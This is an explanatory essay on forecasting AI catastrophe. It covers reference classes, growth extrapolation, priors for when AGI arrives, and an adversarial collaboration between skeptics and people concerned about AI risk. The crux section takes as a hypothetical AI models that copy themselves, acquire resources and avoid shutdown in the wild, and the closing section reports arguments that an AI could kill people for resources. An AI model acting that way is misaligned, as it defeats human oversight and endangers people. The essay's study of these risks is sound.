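Eight years before Kokotajlo's essay, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, proposed a smaller change of wording in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). He wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Saying "the" favours one reference class and hides the uncertainty about whether it is the right one. It also tends to end a conversation, while talking about several outside views leads people to discuss how much weight each should get.

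*Model Combination and Adjustment* was partly a response to a complaint by Yudkowsky. He didn't believe anyone could know that the economy's next doubling time would be between a month and a year, and thought forecasters got such specific answers by relying on a single favourite reference class. The paper recommends combining several classes, weighted by relevance, and then adjusting for anything particular you know about the case. To choose a restaurant in a new city, for example, you might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and your usual liking for Asian food, and settle on a Thai place. If you then eat a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, you should change your forecast of how much you will enjoy dinner.

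Muehlhauser also gives a case in which causal reasoning predicted better than extending the past trend. Individual processors had kept getting faster for decades, through several kinds of hardware. The trend suggested this would continue, but someone who understood the physics could see that energy use and heat would stop it around 2005. It stopped in 2004. After a reader suspected hindsight, a researcher working for Muehlhauser looked through the chip industry's old forecasts. The researcher reported under *Model Combination and Adjustment* that the industry had foreseen the main obstacles and dated them quite accurately, but found nobody who had predicted outright that progress would stall. The industry's published targets for chip speed stayed far too high until 2007, so even people who knew the causal argument didn't act as if they were sure of it.

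Combining methods works best when forecasters can check the weights against a track record. After fifty dinners, you know whether your friend or the reviews predict your enjoyment better. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe, and the answer can depend heavily on the weights. If a causal argument gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and a comparison with past technologies gives 1 percent, equal weights produce 20.5 percent. With a tenth of the weight on the causal argument, the result is 4.9 percent. Two people who agree on both estimates and on averaging them can therefore still differ by a factor of about four. Averaging also can't remove an error that every method shares. If all the reference classes come from a world in which humans did the research, we can't learn what happens when machines do it by adding more such classes.

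Kokotajlo criticizes a cruder version of Tetlock's method, in which people apply some outside-view methods, use inside-view methods only if they feel like experts, and then weight the results by intuition. He denies that Tetlock recommends this. Tetlock advises everyone, not just experts, to adjust for the details of a case, and experts' own detailed forecasts have often done badly. In Kokotajlo's summary of Tetlock's method, a forecaster first breaks the question into parts, then looks for a base rate for each and adjusts cautiously. The forecaster then repeats the exercise from other perspectives and combines the results. The first step already requires some understanding of how the case works.

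Kokotajlo suspects that sorting methods into an "outside" pile and an "inside" pile and averaging the two is no better than doing the same with any other two piles, though either probably beats pure intuition. He called the crude version of this approach "bogus" in the essay, but later told a reader that the word was too strong.

### Yudkowsky's objection in "Inadequate Equilibria"

Kokotajlo refers readers to Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* for a full argument against the crude version. Yudkowsky worries that people who learn about the outside view soon stop building causal models. He describes a founder who expected his company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry. The founder's customers would use the product differently from that industry's customers, but the founder felt that thinking through how they would benefit was too close to fantasy. Yudkowsky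 thought the founder needed a causal model to decide what to do next, and that an industry average couldn't supply one. He wasn't asking the founder to be more confident.

Yudkowsky also attacks a rule he finds behind much of this modesty, that people should judge their own reliability only by a very general description of themselves. "I use a method of reasoning that I think is good" describes cranks as well as careful scientists, so under the rule nobody may claim to be more reliable than the average of that whole group. The rule implies that the first superintelligent machine should conclude it is a patient in a psychiatric hospital, because everyone who previously believed they were far more intelligent than humans was wrong. It also implies that people who are awake should give themselves about a one-in-three chance of being asleep, since many dreamers don't know they are dreaming.

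These examples refute the rule as stated, because it discards evidence that clearly matters. They are much weaker objections to Muehlhauser's proposal, which lets the machine adjust for information it has about itself. Yudkowsky's stronger objection to any fixed method is that a forecaster should use all the evidence, including evidence about how well a particular argument fits the facts.

People often use such evidence badly, and the book gives one of Yudkowsky's own mistakes as an example. He spent a couple of months carefully designing a lesson on sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed when a group leader tried it, and Yudkowsky concluded that he should always test a rough version first. He accepts that many people can't easily abandon a theory when the evidence contradicts it, and that they might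 do better with fewer theories. He would still rather see people learn to abandon theories, even if most of them fail at first.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

People have kept using these arguments as AI has improved. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, an August 2025 essay, applies them to personal plans instead of catastrophe. It argues that base rates for careers, research and new companies come from people who worked without AI, so they no longer predict what readers can achieve. A project can still fail completely, but the best possible result is now far better. The essay therefore urges readers to be more ambitious, and to act quickly because AI may soon not need them.

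*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* is right that a base rate can stop applying when the conditions behind it change, but it doesn't establish how much they had changed when it was written. A mathematician replied that AI tools sped up their work by 1.25 times at best, and asked for examples of people getting the fivefold gains the essay seemed to imply. At 1.25 times, a ten-year project takes eight years, and the old base rates remain a decent guide. AI tools have become much stronger since, so that figure is probably out of date. Some base rates could survive even a large speed-up, though. If every founder can build a product in a weekend, each has more competitors, and the share of companies that succeed may hardly change. The essay also uses a reference class itself when it looks for lessons in the invention of writing, the industrial revolution and the rise of computers.

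An exchange in January 2026 was closer to Kokotajlo's original complaint. McAleese (2026), in *IABIED Book Review*, weighed the arguments of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against those of its critics. In his conclusion, he described the outside view as treating advanced AI like other powerful technologies, such as the internet, nuclear energy and biotechnology. A commenter linked to Kokotajlo's essay and strongly objected that McAleese had picked one reference class, or really just an analogy, and labelled it the outside view.

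The objection is sound. The internet and nuclear energy differ greatly in their risk of catastrophe, so the answer depends on which of them AI resembles more, and calling the comparison an outside view doesn't help decide that. McAleese replied that the conclusion was probably the weakest part of his review, because he had found it hard to reconcile the two sides and had looked for a middle ground. He now preferred the AI researcher Chris Olah's approach of assigning probabilities to different levels of difficulty in aligning AI and considering which safety techniques would be enough at each level.

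## How the choice of reference class changes the forecast

McAleese's trouble with the internet and nuclear energy is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, an outcome can be common in one and rare in another, and the data alone don't settle which class is right. Economic growth is an extreme example. Depending on which years they include, forecasters can predict either that the world economy will keep growing at about 2.5 percent a year or that it will become infinitely large around 2047.

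### The problem in philosophy

Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* uses the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5 percent of dogs have fleas, you might put the chance that Flint has them at 5 percent. But Flint is also a dachshund, a small dog and a brown dog, and fleas may be more or less common in each of those groups.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic answer, which is to use the narrowest class for which you have reliable statistics. The logician John Venn had worked out most of this rule in 1866. If you know how many dachshunds have fleas, you can ignore the figure for dogs in general. The rule works well when one class contains the other, but often neither does. Suppose 60 percent of small-breed dogs live to twelve and 40 percent of boarhounds do. Dachshunds are both, and you have no figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach's advice was to make no judgment. Thorn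 thinks it reasonable to say that a particular dachshund's chance is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, an approach he shares with the philosopher Henry Kyburg. For AI, such a range can be too wide to be much use.

A reference class can also be too narrow. The narrowest class that contains Flint is Flint alone, and the share of that class that lives to twelve is either 0 or 100 percent, but you can't tell which without already knowing whether Flint will live to twelve. Kyburg noticed that you can rig a class as well. If you group Flint with all the dachshunds that died before twelve, the class is narrow, its statistics are reliable, and almost none of its members reach twelve. Philosophers usually rule out such classes by requiring natural categories, but Thorn complains that they have not explained what makes a category natural enough.

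The philosopher Wesley Salmon preferred the broadest homogeneous class, meaning one where no relevant way of dividing it would change the rate. That is a sensible aim, but to tell which divisions are relevant to a dog's lifespan, for example, you first need to know what affects it.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that people can't escape the reference class problem by adopting a different theory of probability. Thorn is more hopeful. He points out that those who call the problem fatal usually describe it without showing that every solution must fail. He is probably right about dogs, since anyone who wants better statistics can collect them.

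### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Trend extrapolation raises the same problem, because the forecaster has to choose which series to extend. A forecast for 2050 could extend the trend since 1870 or the trend since farming began.

Income per person in the richest countries has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for a century and a half, a period that included the spread of electricity, cars and computers. Someone who extrapolates from that series expects growth to continue at about the same rate. A shorter series for the whole world gives a similar forecast. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) fitted a curve to growth from 1960 to 2014, which slowed from about 3.2 percent in 1980 to 2.7 percent, and found growth levelling off near 2.5 percent.

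Longer series look completely different. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) covers the years 1 to 1973 and describes output with a hyperbola, a curve that climbs faster the higher it gets. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* extends similar curves into the future and estimates that they become infinite in 2052, give or take ten years.

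### Roodman's model

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) presents the most careful version of the accelerating curve. Its series starts in 10,000 BC, with an estimated 4 million people living on $400 a year each, for a world output of $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Roodman left out earlier periods because the figures are mostly conjecture and because he thinks human society took on its modern character only after language evolved.

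In its simplest form, without the randomness he adds later, the equation is:

dY/dt = s · Y^(1+B)

Y is world output, the left-hand side is its annual increase, and s is a constant. B determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, the economy grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If B is above 0, a bigger economy grows by a larger percentage.

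Roodman's curve passes $500 trillion ten years before output becomes infinite and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies a B of about 0.56. Each doubling then takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. Starting from 2019, output doubles in nine years, then in six, then in four, then in less than three. These times get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only 28 years, so output becomes infinite in 2047. Any B above 0 makes output infinite at some finite date, and a smaller B only postpones that date.

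History is not this smooth, so Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry over into later years. He hoped this would make the explosion possible rather than inevitable. But in simulations starting from 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance of no explosion ever was 1 in 10^69. That absurd figure includes the randomness of history and the uncertainty in fitting the curve, but not the possibility that growth follows a different equation.

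Roodman thinks the model's infinite output is a sign that something the model leaves out will start to matter, such as the time people need to adopt an invention. Output could still become enormous, and he considers AI the most likely cause. But output could also collapse. When he added to the model natural resources that a growing economy uses up, explosive growth came a thousand years sooner and output then crashed.

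An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman's curve implies that output should grow by about 8.5 percent in 2026. The World Bank projected 2.5 percent, partly because a conflict in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, according to Fortune (2026). One bad year is weak evidence against a 12,000-year trend, but growth had been below the model's predictions since 1990.

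### Why the choice of series depends on a theory

Choosing between these series requires some idea of why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up. Roodman explains the acceleration with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, people have four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output triples twice, to 36. Growth accelerates because a richer economy can afford more of everything, including new ideas, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

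Robert Solow's standard growth model has nearly the same parts as Roodman's but produces steady growth, because Solow assumed that technology and the number of workers grow at fixed rates, however rich the economy becomes. Roodman's curve and a steady 2 percent growth rate therefore differ mainly in whether technology and labour respond to output.

A single theory may explain both periods. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the same grantmaker as Roodman's, points to the demographic transition, in which people began having fewer children as societies grew richer. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Once higher incomes stopped producing larger families, that loop broke and growth in the leading countries settled at a constant rate. If AI can do the work of people,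 and investors can buy as much of it as they like, the loop could start again.

On this theory, the steady series of the last 150 years is the right guide as long as human labour stays essential, and the long series becomes relevant again once machines can replace that labour. A forecaster who uses the steady series assumes that AI won't replace human labour. That assumption is an inside view about AI, even if the forecaster only extends a line on a chart and never mentions AI.

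The labels "outside view" and "inside view" don't help to choose between the series either, because both sides can truthfully claim to be following history. When Roodman reissued his technical paper in 2026, he presented the accelerating model as the outside view. He called growth of 2.5 percent or less an inside view, because people expect it for specific reasons, such as slower population growth and fewer poor countries left to catch up. Yet *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* reached the same 2.5 percent by fitting a curve to the record, and some economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed rejected double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it.

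### Davidson's priors for the arrival of AGI

Anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive has to choose a reference class without a series of past cases to extrapolate from, because nobody has built AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only how much effort was going into it and that AGI had not yet arrived. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

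The mathematician Laplace had a rule for such questions, which he illustrated by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed for 64 years, so under this rule the chance of success is 1/66 in the next year and about 20 percent within 16 years.

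Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956 with no failures yet on record, gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. The rule's answers also depend on the unit of time. Counting months instead of years raises the chance of AGI within the first ten years to 99 percent.

He therefore lets the forecaster choose the starting probability. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is:

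1 / (N + n/v)

The number v controls how fast failures lower the estimate, and Davidson usually sets it to 1. With v at 1 and N at 300, the chance of AGI in 2021, after 64 failures, is 1/364, so the chance of another failure is 363/364. For 2022 it is 364/365. Multiplying these fractions for the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 cancels most of the terms and leaves 363/379, or a 95.8 percent chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 and a 4.2 percent chance of AGI. Laplace's rule is the same calculation with N set to 2.

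So the answer depends mostly on N, and Davidson uses four reference classes to choose it. The last column of the table shows the result of his formula for each class.

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
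| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | About ten under way, with fewer than one in twenty likely to succeed within a decade | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved per year | 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies most informative, although he picked his examples from fields that had succeeded. The conjectures have the best data, but he finds them least informative because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. Reichenbach's rule is to use a class that is both narrow and well documented, and none of these four is both. Davidson calls all the arguments from these classes "fairly weak" and settles on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance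 of AGI by 2036.

Other choices widen the range of forecasts. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research, instead of a year, the central estimate doubles to 8 percent, because the number of researchers is growing fast. If trials are defined by computing power, it is 15 percent. One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Starting the count then reduces the 4.2 percent estimate to 0.22 percent, because it adds thousands of years of failure. Davidson objects that technology moved far more slowly in ancient times, so those years should count for less. He is surely right, but his objection relies on a view about what causes inventions, which can't be derived from the list of failures.

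Davidson weights several versions by intuition and arrives at about 8 percent by 2036, though plausible choices give anything from 1 to 18 percent. The full study's reviewers included Hájek and Hanson, and reviewers suggested other reference classes.

The method deliberately leaves out how close researchers are to AGI. In the version that counts years, the progress from 2021 to 2025 appears only as five more failures, which lower the yearly chance of AGI from 1/364 to 1/369. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to adjust for such evidence, and by now the adjustment matters far more than the starting point. His calculation still helps show why decades of failure, though often cited, are not a strong reason to think AGI is far away. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries would hardly be surprised by 64 years without it.

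### Erdil and Besiroglu on explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, ask what would happen to the economy once AI could do most or all human work. They weigh three arguments for explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30 percent in a year, and nine against.

The main argument for accelerating growth is the feedback loop that Davidson describes. Investment can increase the number of machines but can't directly increase the number of people. If AI can replace workers, investment can increase the supply of labour too, and some of the extra output pays for research that makes both labour and machines more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, even though new ideas get harder to find, growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling all the workers and machines raises output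 by more than about 60 percent.

They also consider an economy in which technology doesn't improve. Using 2023 hardware prices and a middle estimate of the brain's computing power, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. Growth would then pass 30 percent if people invested about a fifth of output, roughly what Western countries have saved in the past. This result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, people would have to invest all of their output, though falling hardware prices would reduce the share needed.

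Even partial automation could cause a large one-time jump in output. In one example, machines do 90 percent of tasks almost for free, people move to the other 10 percent, and output rises a hundredfold. That is growth of 58 percent a year if the rise takes ten years, but only 12 percent, which would not count as explosive, if it takes forty. The speed of adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, therefore matters even to someone who accepts the size of the jump.

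One of the nine objections relies on a reference class of past technologies. Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers changed how people live without speeding up growth in the leading economies, so a new technology probably won't either. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this for technologies in general, including fusion power. They think AI is an exception because labour is the most important input that people can't increase by investing, and no earlier technology could replace it in every kind of work. They judge this objection very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Their judgement depends on growth models that, like Hanson's theories, have been tested only on economies where people did the work. Someone who trusts the models less has reason to stay closer to the low base rate.

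They calculate their own base rate for another objection, that a scarce input such as land or energy will hold growth back. Growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude, since the farming era, with one bottleneck, when population stopped keeping pace. By a version of Laplace's rule, the chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold is 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5), or 40 percent. This figure also depends on where the count begins. Hanson's doubling times for his growth modes imply that growth has sped up by about 4.2 orders of magnitude since the hunting era. With one bottleneck over that longer span, the chance falls to 19 percent.

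Erdil and Besiroglu then lower their 40 percent estimate after examining particular inputs. People use about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and buildings cover only 1 or 2 percent of habitable land. China also sustained growth of around 10 percent a year, so factories and equipment can multiply quickly. They conclude that a bottleneck is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Tetlock recommends this order, starting with a base rate and then adjusting for details, and here the details contributed much to the conclusion.

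They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that any probability below 20 percent is unreasonably low. They don't treat the nine objections as independent, because the objections share causes. If very capable AI is good at getting around obstacles, it will probably get around several of them. If the objections were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of being decisive, the chance that at least one was decisive would be 61 percent.

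An accurate growth forecast could still fail to predict a catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's main expectation, that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If he is right, neither series contains any warning. People worried about extinction may prefer a different reference class, such as species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

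### Testing one class against another

Reference classes can still differ in quality. Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before a given date, simulating many possible paths to that date, and checking where the true figure fell among them. If the model were right, the 14 figures he checked would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. Instead, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the early industrial revolution. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the simulations.

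An accelerating curve underestimated the industrial revolution and overestimated recent growth. A forecaster who assumed steady growth would have done better since 1990 but much worse in the nineteenth century, so which series forecasts better depends on the period. Davidson's theory has an advantage over both curves because it explains why the better series changed, but economists worked out that explanation when they already knew about the slowdown. The successes Erdil and Besiroglu list for the theory are all facts about the past, so no one has yet tested whether it can predict a change in advance.

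Forecasters can apply other checks without waiting. Salmon's idea of a homogeneous class suggests looking for a division that changes the rate. Splitting the long growth series at about 1900 changes it, which counts against treating 12,000 years as one pattern. A good method should also give the same answer when someone merely rewords the question, but Laplace's rule gives a different answer when the forecaster counts in months instead of years. Davidson adds that the starting probability is too high if the reasoning that gives AGI a fair chance would also predict many other revolutionary technologies within ten years. These checks eliminate bad choices, but several reasonable ones remain, and their answers range from 1 to 18 percent.

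If two ways of grouping customers predict different death rates, a life insurer can wait a year and see which was closer across thousands of people. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters can't test reference classes against repeated cases in the same way.

Forecasters can watch growth as AI takes over more work, but this may tell them little until late. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what happens if machines take over 1 percent of tasks each year while the remaining tasks still limit output. Growth is slow at first and becomes extremely fast only near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. World growth of 2.5 percent in 2026 matches a forecast based on the steady series, but it is also roughly what someone who expects explosive growth decades later should expect now.

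## An eight-week experiment on why forecasters and AI experts disagree

Forecasters can't check their reference classes against repeated catastrophes, but people who disagree can still examine each other's reasons and work out what evidence would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were very worried about AI and people who were much less worried look for the source of their disagreement. The experiment is the most direct test available of whether the two sides disagree because of their methods or because of their beliefs about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

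### The tournament behind it

The institute had already tried once to get the two sides to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters gave probabilities for various threats to humanity and explained their reasons. It ran from June to October 2022 and included four months of discussion, with incentives for sharing good arguments. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that people in policy debates assume these risks are big enough to matter but rarely state the probability they start from.

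The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent. Experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much. Their short-term forecasts about AI were often close, so they seemed to disagree mostly about its long-term effects.

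Some readers blamed the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The 2023 experiment was partly a response to these complaints.

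### Twenty-two people who disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, recommended many of them. The name "skeptic" is slightly misleading, since several skeptics said even a 1 percent risk was alarmingly high.

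The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which each summarized the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

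| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but persuasion accounts for little of that. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4, which was released just before the project began. Some skeptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, all by tiny amounts.

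Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The groups might misunderstand each other, expect different things by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or have different worldviews that affect much more than their opinions about AI.

### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end, participants wrote down the three arguments they thought were best on each side. Both groups described the skeptics' case in much the same way, saying that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. Both also said that the concerned group's case rested on fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on AI companies to be careless. But skeptics often cited precaution, the idea that society should prepare for the worst even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants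 seldom did, perhaps because they didn't think the worst was unlikely.

This makes simple misunderstanding a poor explanation for the disagreement. The researchers call the evidence against it "moderate" in one part of their report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the summaries themselves without asking participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants said unprompted that it hadn't.

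People who take part in adversarial collaborations often keep their opinions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had collaborated on research with their opponents. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they hadn't, and 41 percent that it was complicated. So the failure to converge isn't by itself evidence of anything unusual about AI.

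### How the researchers scored a crux

If the disagreement came from different expectations about the next few years, the groups should agree much more once they know what happened. To test this without waiting until 2030, participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. These two numbers and a participant's overall forecast determine the chance they assign to catastrophe if the event doesn't happen.

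A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. People will probably learn nothing from an event that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, however much it would change their minds. The researchers therefore weighted each change of mind by its probability.

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities. The researchers scored this question for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. They illustrate the result with the median pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

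| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The score takes three steps.

1. Combine the two people's chances for the event. The researchers use the geometric mean of the odds, which are 0.176 for Blake and 0.460 for Yael. The mean is 0.285, or a probability of 22.2 percent.
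2. Measure the disagreement now and after each answer. For forecasts p and q, it is (p − q) × log₁₀[p(1 − q) / q(1 − p)]. This is what each person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other is right, added together. The result is 0.493 now, 0.696 if METR finds the abilities and 0.401 if it doesn't.
3. Average the two later figures. 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 is about 0.466, roughly 5 percent less than the disagreement now.

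In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, apparently because they applied the 5.35 percent reduction on the logarithmic scale to the gap in percentage points.

If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael end up further apart, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly moves. The expected agreement comes from the more likely case, in which years pass without such a finding and Yael becomes a little less worried.

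Other participants reacted differently to the same question. Kim, a skeptic, would raise an estimate of 0.02 percent to 5 percent if METR found the abilities, because an AI that spread secretly like a virus would be hard to hunt down. Ume, who was concerned, would lower one of 60 percent to 3 percent, reasoning that hardly anyone would test for such abilities in the open and that a system that openly displayed them would most likely be aligned.

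### What near-term events could settle

The next table gives the median answers for several questions. All are about events by 2030 except the one on growth.

| Event | Chance of the event: concerned / skeptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned / skeptics | Catastrophe if it doesn't: concerned / skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
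| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| The superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
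| World output jumps 15% above its previous record in a year, by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | 19.8% / 0.10% |

Even when both groups imagine the same event, their forecasts differ by at least a factor of 25 in the table. Several questions often debated in public didn't matter to the median member of either group, including whether American growth averages 4 percent and whether the government requires testing of AI systems before release.

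Events before 2030 might explain more than 5 percent of the disagreement, because that figure is for one question and the researchers didn't ask what people would think after several surprises at once. The skeptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent. A question about an event they consider nearly impossible could score badly even if the event would change their estimate a great deal.

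Individuals' best questions were also more informative than their group's best question. At least half of the concerned participants would learn about 5 percent or more as much from the answer to their best question as from an oracle who told them whether AI causes the catastrophe. For at least half of the skeptics, the figure was about 10 percent or more. So near-term evidence matters to people, but they differ on which evidence.

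### Longer-term expectations

The groups' answers looked much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, a halving of the population, and very low human well-being.

| When a bad outcome first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
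| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that much of the dispute is about timing. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the groups seem to have had different outcomes in mind. For the period before 2100, the skeptics' median answers to the separate questions add up to 6.5 percent for very low well-being and less than 0.1 percent for extinction. The concerned group's add up to 3 percent and 15.5 percent, respectively. The survey didn't ask about extinction separately for later centuries, so the skeptics may mostly expect surveillance states and misery rather than extinction.

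The disagreement is partly about timing. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outdo humans in over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays like those Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They also gave a 20 percent chance that society would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4 percent. Concerned participants thought AI would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world through people and computer networks, without needing robots.

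They also disagreed about what an advanced AI would want. Skeptics said that only a small share of possible goals require everyone's death. One of them, Gus, thought an AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Concerned participants appealed to instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would all find it useful to gain resources and remove threats. On this view, an AI could kill people to get the energy and materials they live on, even if it didn't hate them.

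Skeptics put a lot of weight on the difficulty of killing everyone, including people in remote places. This explains part of the gap but not most of it. When the question was whether AI would kill at least 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the skeptics. The groups also disagreed about how society would respond. Skeptics thought people would notice the danger and act, while concerned participants thought competition for money and power would prevail.

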